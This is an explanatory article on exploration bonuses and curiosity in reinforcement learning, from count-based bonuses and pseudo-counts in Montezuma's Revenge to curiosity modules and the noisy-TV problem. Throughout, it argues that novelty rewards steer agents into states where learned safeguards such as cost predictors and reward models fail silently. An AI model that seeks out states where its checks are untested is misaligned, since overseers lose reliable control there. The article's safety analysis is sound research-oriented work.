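# Exploration bonuses and curiosity: do they drive AI agents into untested situations?

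## What an exploration bonus is and why it raises a safety question

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a learning agent earns for reaching situations it has rarely seen or predicts badly. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers devised these bonuses because a program that acts at random almost never finds a reward many steps away. They have used them in games and robotics, and more recently to train language models, as in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025). The bonuses may also create a safety risk, because designers test an AI system mostly in situations they expect, and rewarding novelty pushes the system into situations they haven't tested.

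The agent is the learning program. At each step it is in a state (such as the picture on a game screen or the position of a robot's arm), takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. The task reward, or "extrinsic reward" in the literature, is the reward for doing the job itself, such as points in the game. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time, where each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such an agent learns only from data that its own actions produce, so it learns only about the parts of its world that it visits.

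### Why random action fails when reward is rare

The simplest way to explore is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. This works adequately when rewards are frequent. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an example where it fails badly. A diver starts at the top left of a grid with N rows and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the opposite corner holds either treasure or a bomb, and the diver can reach it only by moving right N times in a row. The diver does not know beforehand which of its two controls means "right" in a given cell.

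In a grid with N rows, a diver that acts at random needs 2^N attempts on average to see inside the chest, which is 1,024 for ten rows and more than a million for twenty. The most efficient diver remembers which control moved it right in each cell, repeats those moves, and guesses only in cells it has not visited. It needs (N+1)/2 attempts on average, or about ten for twenty rows.

The task reward can make an agent less likely to find the treasure than if it moved at random. In the version that *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses, each move to the right carries a tiny penalty, so until the diver finds the treasure, moving left looks best everywhere. An agent that learns only from the task reward would therefore learn to stay away from the treasure.

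Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a robot that earns reward only when a ball moves, but the ball is out of reach. To move it, the robot has to push a joystick that drives a toy crane, which pushes the ball. With random motor commands, the robot rarely even touches the joystick. When experimenters let it set its own goals and practise the ones on which it was improving fastest, it learned to move its hand, then the joystick, then the crane, and within a few hours the ball.

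### How the bonus works

Most methods add the bonus to the task reward. In the form that Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give:

total reward = task reward + weight × bonus

The designer sets the weight and may lower it as training goes on. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the agent can count how many times it has taken each action in each state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a bonus of β/√n, where n is this count and β is a constant. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 when n is 1, 0.1 when n is 100 and 0.01 when n is 10,000. The formula is undefined at n = 0, so Strehl and Littman start every untried action at the highest long-run value that any policy could earn. If rewards are at most 1 and the discount factor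 γ is 0.99, that starting value is 100.

The square root comes from a standard statistical bound. If an agent has tried an action n times and averaged the rewards, each between 0 and 1, the true average is within about 1.36/√n of the observed one, with 95 per cent confidence. The margin is 0.14 after 100 trials and 0.014 after 10,000. An agent that adds a bonus of this shape is judging each action by the upper end of the plausible range for its average reward.

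That is optimism in the technical sense, which means treating uncertain options as if they were good so that the agent tries them. The agent gains if the option is good, and if it is bad, the new data narrow the range and the agent moves on. Pessimism treats uncertain options as if they were bad, so that the agent avoids them until it knows them better. Many safety methods are based on pessimism. The same uncertainty can therefore attract or repel an agent, depending on whether the designer adds a bonus or a penalty for it.

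Strehl and Littman also put the bonus inside the calculation of long-run value:

value of an action = average reward so far + γ × expected value of the best next action + β/√n

A thoroughly familiar state therefore gains value if it leads to an unfamiliar one. An agent that plans with this equation will cross twenty familiar states to reach a new one, which the random diver could not do.

One of the idea's two main roots is the bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payoffs. In 1985, Lai and Robbins worked out the lowest achievable rate of loss. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) then showed that a simple rule achieves that rate up to a constant factor. The gambler adds √(2 ln n / m) to each machine's average payoff, where n counts all plays and m counts plays of that machine, and plays the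 machine with the highest total.

The other origin is curiosity, an exploration bonus based on the agent's own prediction error or uncertainty. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described rewarding an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction, so that it would seek out what it did not yet understand. The paper noted that this method has a flaw when the world is partly random, because the model keeps making errors and the reward never stops. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward changes in the model's reliability instead of its errors. In an artificial world with 100 states, the model improved up to ten times faster than under random search.

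### Noise, traps and safeguards

Schmidhuber's flaw depends on the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible (or "epistemic") uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove, while noise (or "aleatoric uncertainty") is randomness that no amount of data removes. Someone who has tossed a bent coin 10,000 times knows its bias to within about a percentage point but still cannot be sure how the next toss will land.

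A bonus based on counts falls with every toss, but one based on raw prediction error does not. This produces the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent stays with a source of noise because it never becomes predictable. Counting works poorly when states are camera images, because hardly any state occurs twice. Agents can then use pseudo-counts, which are estimates, derived from a probability model, of how often a state or similar states have been seen. Caron and colleagues add that any bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, or it may permanently pull the trained policy away from the task.

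None of this concerns harm. In a later paper, *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), Schmidhuber explicitly set aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat."

The mathematical guarantees have a similar gap. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, their agent does almost as well as any policy could from its current state on all but a limited number of steps. The proof does not restrict when the bad steps come. It also judges the agent only against what is still possible from its current state. If a robot drives down a stairwell and lands on its back, no policy could do better from there, so its behavior counts as optimal. The stairwell is a trap, a state from which the agent cannot get back to the states it could reach before. This kind of guarantee does not measure what the agent loses by entering a trap.

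Designers therefore add protections, many of which are learned. A learned safeguard is a component that is trained on data and meant to keep behaviour acceptable. Examples are a reward model (a network trained on human judgments to score behaviour), a cost predictor that estimates how harmful an action would be, and the safety training of a language model. An untested state is a situation that is rare or absent in the data designers used to train and check the safeguards.

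Another protection is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, by penalizing a new policy for departing from a reference policy, which is a trusted or earlier policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all actions, where p is the new policy's probability of taking an action and q is the reference policy's.

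Suppose that in some state the reference policy brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1, while the new policy does each half the time. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

or 0.74 bits if the logarithm has base 2. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the reference policy never takes, the divergence is infinite.

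A KL penalty is a deduction from reward proportional to this number. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty here is about 0.05. An exploration bonus of 1/√n is larger than the penalty for roughly the first 380 visits and smaller afterwards. The two terms have opposing effects, so where the agent goes depends on their relative size.

### The argument, and a gap in it

The worry about exploration bonuses can now take the form of a short argument.

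1. The bonus is highest where the agent has little data.
2. A learned safeguard errs most where its data are thin.
3. So an agent trained on the bonus will tend to reach the states where its safeguards are least reliable.

The first premise is true by construction for a bonus based on counts, but for curiosity it is true only to the extent that the agent's prediction errors reflect uncertainty that more experience could reduce, rather than noise.

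The second premise is an empirical generalization, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) support in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They report that speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their mistakes. They warn that safety checks which depend on trained systems "may fail silently and unpredictably" on data unlike their training data. The silence matters as much as the error because the agent could stop or ask for help if the safeguard signaled when its output was unreliable. The premise has exceptions. Some safeguards generalize well beyond their training data, and a safeguard trained on wrong labels will make errors even on inputs like those it was trained on. Researchers have measured how the errors grow for reward models.

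The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because "little data" refers to a different set of data in each. The bonus depends on the agent's own record of visits, while the safeguard's reliability depends on the data its designers fitted it to, and a state can be missing from one set and common in the other.

Take a delivery robot in a building with 100 rooms. It has a learned cost predictor that warns of collisions, and it has visited 50 of the rooms so far. Any room falls into one of four cells:

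| | Predictor has data on the room | Predictor has no data on the room |
|---|---|---|
| **New to the robot** | High bonus, reliable warnings | High bonus, unreliable warnings |
| **Familiar to the robot** | Low bonus, reliable warnings | Low bonus, unreliable warnings |

The worry concerns the top right cell. In the top left, the bonus works as intended and adds no risk, because the robot enters a room that is new to it but that engineers have recorded thoroughly. The bottom right cell is also dangerous, but removing the bonus would not reduce the danger. A robot that has crossed a loading dock 10,000 times on its rounds earns almost no bonus there, yet if nobody recorded the dock, the predictor's warnings about it are unreliable.

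How many rooms fall into the top right cell depends on where the predictor's data came from.

| Source of the predictor's data | New rooms with data | New rooms without data | Share of new rooms without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rooms picked at random | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| The robot's 50 rooms and 30 others | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| The robot's 50 rooms only | 0 | 50 | 100% |

If the 80 rooms are picked at random, the predictor has data on the same share of new rooms as familiar ones, on average, so the bonus does not steer the robot towards rooms without data. But the bonus does make the robot travel more, and a robot that visits all 50 new rooms enters an average of ten rooms without data that it would have missed on its old rounds. If the predictor's data come only from rooms the robot has already visited, the argument holds in full, because every room that earns a high bonus is one the predictor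 has no data on.

Real systems are often closer to that last case than to random sampling. Designers commonly fit a safeguard to the behaviour of an earlier version of the same agent, because that is the behaviour they have data on. The layout of the environment can have the same effect. For example, neither the robot nor the engineers will have spent much time in a room behind two locked doors. The effect also builds over time, because the bonus shrinks wherever the agent has been. Once the agent has been through every situation the engineers recorded, any remaining bonus is for situations they did not record.

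Exploration can also fix the problem it exposes. As long as the robot's first visit to an unrecorded room doesn't end in a trap, people can label what it finds and refit the predictor, so that each visit makes the next one safer.

### The warning of 2016

Amodei and colleagues stated the general problem in its standard form, as safe exploration, the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions do not have harmful or irreversible consequences that outweigh the value of what the agent learns. A bad experiment in an Atari game only loses points, but outside the game it may destroy the agent or leave it stuck. They observed that agents that explore through occasional random actions or optimism about untried actions make no attempt to avoid danger. They suggested that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan for a long time, could do more harm than random action, because a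 coherent bad policy may be more insidious than scattered bad moves.

They offered this as a conjecture, without an experiment. In the diver example with twenty rows, a diver acting at random opens the chest about once in a million attempts, while the efficient diver opens it after about ten, even when it contains the bomb.

But Amin and colleagues point out that random action can keep repeating the same unsafe action, which is a serious problem for a physical robot. An agent that tracks what it has tried has less reason to repeat a collision. So random action is worse than coherent exploration for hazards close to the starting point, but better for hazards at the end of a long path.

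The usual protection in 2016 was a fixed rule, such as having a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this was enough only when designers can list every failure in advance. For other cases, they proposed exploring in simulation, or confining the agent to a region where people can undo or limit the harm from any action. They also proposed allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. Their other proposal was to start from a baseline policy learned from demonstrations and limit how far exploration departs from it. A KL penalty is one way to impose this limit.

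The argument explains why to expect trouble and the four cells show when to expect it, but finding out how often it happens takes evidence from actual agents and theorems about them. The same three questions apply to each piece of evidence: what does the bonus reward, did that lead the agent to states where nobody had tested its safeguards, and what restrained the agent?

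## Paying for rare states: pseudo-counts in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari 2600 game in which the player works through a pyramid of rooms full of hazards. The first level has 24 rooms. To leave the starting room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. A player who makes a mistake loses a life, and rewards are so far apart that an agent can play for weeks without scoring.

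In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that acts at random faces the diver's problem with deadly obstacles added. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, report that a standard agent averaged 0.02 points after 200 million frames, or about five weeks of continuous play.

A bonus of β/√n depends on n, the number of times the agent has seen the current screen, but hardly any screen appears twice. Even after Bellemare and colleagues shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, there were about 10^1593 possible images. The game can produce only a tiny fraction of them, but the player and the creature can stand in so many different places that the count for the current screen is almost always zero. If every screen has a count of zero, they all earn the same bonus, which then gives the agent no reason to prefer one screen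 over another.

### From probabilities to counts

Bellemare and colleagues got around this with a density model, a program that learns from the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen. They measured how much that probability rises when the model sees the screen once more. It rises sharply for a new kind of screen but barely changes for a very familiar one.

Let p be the model's probability for a screen before the extra sighting and p′ its probability afterwards. Now suppose the model works like a simple tally, in which this screen accounts for N sightings out of a total of n. Then

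p = N/n and p′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The first equation gives N = pn. Substituting that into the second gives p′(n + 1) = pn + 1, so n(p′ − p) = 1 − p′, and therefore

N = p(1 − p′)/(p′ − p)

This N is the pseudo-count. To check the formula, suppose the model simply tallies screens, and one of the 100 sightings so far was of a given screen. Then p = 1/100 and p′ = 2/101, so 1 − p′ = 99/101 and p′ − p = 99/10,100. The formula gives N = 1, which matches the actual count.

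The formula also works for a screen that has never appeared before. If p is 0.001 and rises to 0.0011 after the first sighting, N is about 10, because the screen resembles others the model was trained on. If p is one in a million and rises to 0.001, N is about 0.001, because the screen is unlike any of them. If the probability fell after a sighting, N would be negative, so the method needs a model in which that never happens.

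The bonus that the agent earned was

0.05 × (N + 0.01)^(−1/2)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero and caps the bonus at 0.5. The bonus falls to about 0.05 after one sighting and to 0.005 after 100.

Pseudo-counts also connect counting with curiosity. When p′ is small, N is close to 1/(p′/p − 1), so a low pseudo-count means that the model's prediction has just improved a lot, which Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding in 1991. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, the information gained from a screen, measured as the KL divergence between the model's prior and posterior, is never more than 1/N or 1/√N. A bonus of 1/√N should therefore make an agent explore at least as much as a bonus that rewards information gain directly. In a comparison across 60 games, the 1/√N bonus did better than a bonus for improved prediction after 200 million frames. A bonus of 1/N did poorly,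 possibly because it shrinks too abruptly.

### Fifteen rooms instead of two

The main experiment in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* used five Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection for testing agents. Bellemare and colleagues picked games in which occasional random actions explore badly: Freeway, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, H.E.R.O. and Venture. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the long-run value of each action. The researchers compared a version with no bonus, one with the pseudo-count bonus, and one with no bonus but optimistic starting values for every action. They averaged five runs of each.

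The bonus led to quick progress in several games, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Optimistic starting values helped in Freeway but made little difference elsewhere.

The researchers tracked where the agents went in Montezuma's Revenge by reading the room number from the game's memory, which the agents could not access. After 50 million frames, the agent with a bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without one. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, more than any earlier published agent. One run consistently scored 6,600.

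Those scores depended on both the bonus and a change to how the agent learned. A deep Q-network normally updates the value of an action from its own estimate one step later, so a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier actions. Bellemare and colleagues mixed in the total reward that the agent went on to collect, known as the Monte Carlo return. Without this change, the agent with a bonus still explored much more than the agent with no bonus, but its scores soon collapsed. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, later tested agents with both the bonus and the Monte Carlo return, with only one of them, and with neither. In the hardest games, neither helped much alone, but the two together led to rapid progress. The bonus for a place fades as the agent returns to it, so the agent has to learn the way there before the bonus is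 gone.

### Better counters

Ostrovski and colleagues also replaced the density model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. The new agent's best score beat the old one's in 52 of 57 games. It scored lower in Montezuma's Revenge (2,514 points against 3,706) but far higher in Private Eye (15,807 against 8,359) and Venture (1,356 against 82).

PixelCNN did not fit the theory well. Pseudo-counts grow in step with real counts only if each sighting of a screen changes the model less than the one before, but PixelCNN trained best with updates of constant size. The probability it assigned to a screen also sometimes fell after a sighting. Ostrovski and colleagues treated such falls as no change, and multiplied the measured improvement in prediction by a factor that shrank during training. The resulting pseudo-count therefore depends partly on a schedule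 that the designers chose.

Because the updates never shrink, the network keeps adjusting to recent screens, and the bonus never quite disappears. Ostrovski and colleagues report that the agent kept returning to one side of a room with torches, where there was no reward. They considered this useful, since a lasting bonus for changing rooms gives the agent landmarks to head for. But it is also the kind of permanent distraction from the task that Caron and colleagues warn about. The bonus also ends up rewarding screens the agent hasn't seen lately, rather than screens it has rarely seen.

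The researchers also tried making the multiplier on the measured improvement 10 or 100 times larger, which makes the bonus roughly 3 or 10 times larger. Some runs then reached record peak scores, but performance could become less stable. Some agents achieved high game scores even when trained on the bonus alone, because in games like these, agents both earn points and reach unfamiliar states by getting further into the level.

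Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the density model. Each time the agent reaches a state, their program flips a coin and records +1 or −1 as a label for that state. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the screen. Because the flips are unpredictable, its best prediction is the average of all the labels the state has received.

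That average reveals the count. After one visit it is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After n visits, the square of the average is

(sum of n flips)² / n²

Multiplying out the square gives n products of a flip with itself, each equal to 1, and products of two different flips, which average out to zero. The expected value is therefore n/n², or 1/n. One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the program flips several coins for each visit and averages the squares. The bonus is the square root of that average, which is approximately 1/√n.

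For a state unlike anything in its training data, the network's output tends to be close to zero, which corresponds to an enormous count. Without a correction, the bonus would have vanished in the most novel states, where it should be largest. Lobel and colleagues fixed this by adding the output of a second network with fixed random weights, so that a new state starts with a count of about 1. A learned safeguard can fail for the same reason when its input is unlike its training data.

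The researchers checked the counts in a maze-like grid of 42 × 42 cells, which the agent saw as images. PixelCNN gave the same bonus to cells that the agent had visited once and cells that it had visited 25 times, although the bonus should have been five times as large for the first group. The coin-flip bonuses were close to the true values. They also held up better than random network distillation, a popular bonus based on prediction error, when the researchers made the agent's moves more random. In the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, though, all the bonuses led to similar scores. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applies coin-flip counts to language models' answers, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses pseudo-counts to choose reasoning paths for training.

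### Do the gains carry over to other games?

By 2019, it was hard to tell how much of the progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from the bonuses. Researchers had been changing the learning algorithm and the length of training along with the bonus, and they usually tuned their methods on this one game. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested each bonus with the same agent, trained for 200 million frames. The agent was Rainbow, a stronger successor to the deep Q-network. A fuller version, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), extended the comparison to 60 games.

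These are the average scores in the seven games where exploration is hardest and rewards are rare:

| Game | No bonus | Counts from the 2016 model | Counts from PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
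| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 |

Counting helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but not in any of the other six games. The Private Eye scores deserve little weight because they vary so much during training. The PixelCNN agent averaged 26,765 halfway through and less than half of that at the end. Venture is more informative. Rainbow scored 1,592 there without a bonus, which is higher than the 1,356 achieved with PixelCNN counts in 2017, even though those counts had raised the score from 163.

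Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and hurt about as much in others. The 2016 counter raised the agent's score in Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028, but lowered it in Elevator Action from 75,946 to zero. Neither tuning two of the bonuses on five other games nor training for a billion frames changed the overall result. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide part of the bonus's benefit. It replays surprising experiences more often during training, so it can learn from a rare success without repeating it.

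This is strong evidence that Montezuma's Revenge is not typical, and it weakens the case for using a bonus by default. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the benchmark measured scores and not where the agents went. An agent can score badly because it spends its time looking for new screens.

### What the density model treats as similar

A pseudo-count depends on which screens the model treats as similar. Bellemare and colleagues illustrated this with Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. They left the chicken at the bottom of the screen for 250,000 frames, drove it upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both stages. The pseudo-count for reaching the top started near zero and grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the bottom, because the two kinds of screen share much of their scenery,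 so a place can lose some of its novelty without the agent visiting it.

The 2016 model assigns a probability to each pixel's shade based on up to four neighbours, one to the left and three in the row above, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole screen. It therefore captures which small patches tend to appear in particular places, but largely misses which distant patches tend to appear together.

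A simplified example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose an agent has seen 100 screens. Fifty show a creature on the left and no flame, and fifty show a flame on the right and no creature. A model that treats the two sides as unrelated gives a screen with both a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one sighting, that becomes (51/101)², or about 0.255. The pseudo-count is then

0.25 × 0.745 / 0.005 ≈ 37

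The agent has never seen the creature and the flame together, yet the formula counts the combination as having appeared 37 times. The bonus is therefore about 0.008, instead of the 0.5 for something completely new. If the two hazards are deadly only together, the count does not reflect that danger.

So "new" means new to a particular model of pixels, which need not match what is new to a safeguard. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined why the model treats some states as similar. In other methods, the designer decides which states count as similar. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes several that use hand-made rules, such as shrinking the images drastically and counting how many fall into each bin.

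### Rare to the agent, but untested?

In Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus led the agent into dangerous places that an agent without it hardly ever reached. But the experiment had no learned safeguard that could fail there, and the task reward came from the game's code, which keeps score as reliably in the fifteenth room as in the first. So the new rooms, though rare to the agent, were not untested in the sense that matters for the argument.

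If someone had trained a predictor of fatal moves on the screens that the agent without a bonus saw, it would have had data on two rooms and none on at least 13 of the 15 rooms that the agent with the bonus reached. The delivery robot is in the same position, since its cost predictor has data only on the rooms it has already visited. The room counts therefore support the worry that a bonus takes an agent well beyond the data an ordinary agent would have produced, but they don't measure how badly a predictor would do there.

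Very little discouraged the agent from taking risks. The bonus formula has no term for danger, and an agent that dies loses only the rewards it would otherwise have collected. The game has hazards but no trap in the strict sense, because it restarts in the first room when the agent loses its last life.

The result may even have depended on deaths carrying little penalty. Bellemare and colleagues also ran the bonus with a different learning algorithm, A3C, and compared two ways of handling a lost life. After 200 million frames, the agent averaged 142.5 points when training treated each lost life as the end of the game, and 1,127 when play continued. Under the first rule, the agent's calculations include no rewards or bonuses after a death, so it has more reason to avoid risky places. That could account for some of the gap, although the researchers called the comparison anecdotal and reported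 only scores for it.

Designers can also apply the count to their own data instead of the agent's experience. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself, so nobody has checked the actions that the recordings rarely contain. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pseudo-counts as a form of pessimism to keep the policy away from these actions.

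## Prediction error as curiosity: the maze with a noisy television

A bonus based on prediction error measures how badly the agent predicts what happens next, whereas pseudo-counts measure how familiar a screen is. Schmidhuber's curious agent of 1991 used such a bonus in a world with 100 states. Camera images are harder to predict, because much of what changes in them has nothing to do with the agent.

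Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so a bonus for mispredicted pixels would keep it watching. They sort the causes of change in an image into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle someone else is driving), and things it doesn't control and that can't affect it (such as the leaves). A good bonus should respond only to the first two groups.

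### The intrinsic curiosity module

Their method, the intrinsic curiosity module, has three parts, which all train while the agent plays:

1. An encoder turns the screens before and after an action into two lists of 288 numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes also train the encoder, which therefore learns to keep whatever reveals the agent's action and has no reason to keep the leaves.
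3. A forward model takes the first list and the action, and predicts the second list.

The bonus is the forward model's squared error:

bonus = (η/2) × sum of (predicted feature − actual feature)²

The constant η scales the bonus. Suppose there are two features instead of 288, and the forward model predicts 0.2 and 0.9 when the actual values are 0.5 and 0.5. The squared differences are 0.09 and 0.16, and with η = 1 the bonus is half their sum, 0.125. As the forward model learns what an action does, its error shrinks and so does the bonus.

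Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game, on a map of nine rooms. The agent earned one point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the standard learning algorithm A3C never solved the task without a bonus and always solved it with the module. From 350 steps away, the module achieved a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, while a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. The researchers then repeated the 270-step task with white noise filling 40 per cent of the agent's view. The module still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse than before.

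The filter that removes the leaves can also remove things that matter. The bonus should respond to a vehicle driven by someone else, but the inverse model only has to infer the agent's own action, and it can often do that without representing the vehicle. If the delivery robot used this module, it might earn no bonus for watching a forklift, and so have no incentive to learn how forklifts move.

### Fifty-four environments without a task reward

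In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. The agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended. Burda and colleagues removed the end signal because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity.

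"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four kinds of features for the forward model to predict: raw pixels, features from an inverse model, features from a network that compresses the image, and features from a network with fixed random weights. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75 per cent of the Atari games with inverse-model features, and in 70 per cent with random features. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. In Pong, where curiosity controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator.

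In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity usually raises the score because designers build games so that progress brings new sights. If so, the results reflect how games are designed more than how useful curiosity is for tasks in general.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although their reward included no penalty for it. Dying sent an agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned little bonus there. The 2017 Mario agent also learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward for doing so.

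This protection depends on the agent ending up somewhere familiar after an accident. A robot that drives down a stairwell ends up at the bottom, with a view it has never seen, rather than back at its charging station. A bonus for prediction error would reward it for being there, at least for a while.

### A television and a remote control

One of the mazes had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned one point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any run, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

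Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, and an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They compared how often agents reached the goal during training with and without the television. The television drastically slowed learning with both random features and inverse-model features, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

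Some agents may have escaped the television because of the task reward. An agent that reaches the goal a few times by chance has a reason to leave, while an agent trained only on curiosity would have no such reason. The experiment had too few runs to estimate what share of agents would escape.

Inverse-model features can filter out noise that the agent doesn't influence, such as the white noise in VizDoom, but they failed here because the agent controlled the television. To recognize that the agent has just changed the channel, the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed, so training favors an encoder that keeps information about the picture.

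### Why the error on noise never falls

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin each time the agent presses a button, and the forward model has to predict 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5. It is wrong by 0.5 on every toss, so the squared error is always 0.25.

A model that is still learning does slightly worse. If it predicts the average of the n tosses it has seen, its expected squared error on the next toss is

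0.25 + 0.25/n

The 0.25 is noise, and the 0.25/n is uncertainty about the coin's bias, which shrinks with more tosses. After 100 tosses the total is 0.2525, and about 99 per cent of that is noise.

An agent that explores and finds a new room every ten steps, earning a bonus of 1 each time, averages 0.1 per step. Pressing the button earns at least 0.25 per step forever, so an agent trained to maximize this bonus will stay and press it.

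Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide prediction error into noise, bias (error that remains because the model cannot represent the truth) and variance (error from having too little data). A curious agent should seek out variance, but it observes only the total error.

Bias can trap an agent even when nothing is random. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) imagine a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but where each one will land is so hard to predict that the error stays high, so the robot could keep playing with them instead of trying other objects.

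### Four ways to discount noise

Researchers have tried to build bonuses that respond only to the reducible part of the error. For the coin, ideal versions of the main remedies would give these amounts:

| Tosses seen | Raw prediction error | Disagreement among models, or error minus noise | Improvement from one more toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.0023 |
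| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

With every remedy, the bonus falls towards zero, so the agent eventually leaves the coin. The remedies differ in how well a real network can estimate the bonus from images.

Schmidhuber's remedy, proposed in 1991, was to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from rewarding what surprises the agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. The remedy was hard to apply to images for a long time. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

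Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested an agent that earned a bonus for improving its predictions. The agent stood in the middle of a simulated room and could only turn its gaze. Around it, coloured spheres stood still, moved back and forth, moved at random, or behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo. The agent balanced its attention among the movements that were complex but learnable. It built a significantly more accurate model of the room than agents using ensemble disagreement or random network distillation, which rewards an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network.

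Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained five forward models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the models' disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. The predictions are similar in places the agent has explored thoroughly and differ in new places, where none of the models has training data. For a coin flip coded as 0 or 1, the models all learn to predict 0.5, so the variance disappears even though every prediction is still wrong. The agent can calculate this bonus before it acts, because it doesn't depend on what happens next.

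**Subtracting the noise.** Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a network to predict both the next screen and how far off that prediction was likely to be. The bonus is

squared error − η × predicted variance

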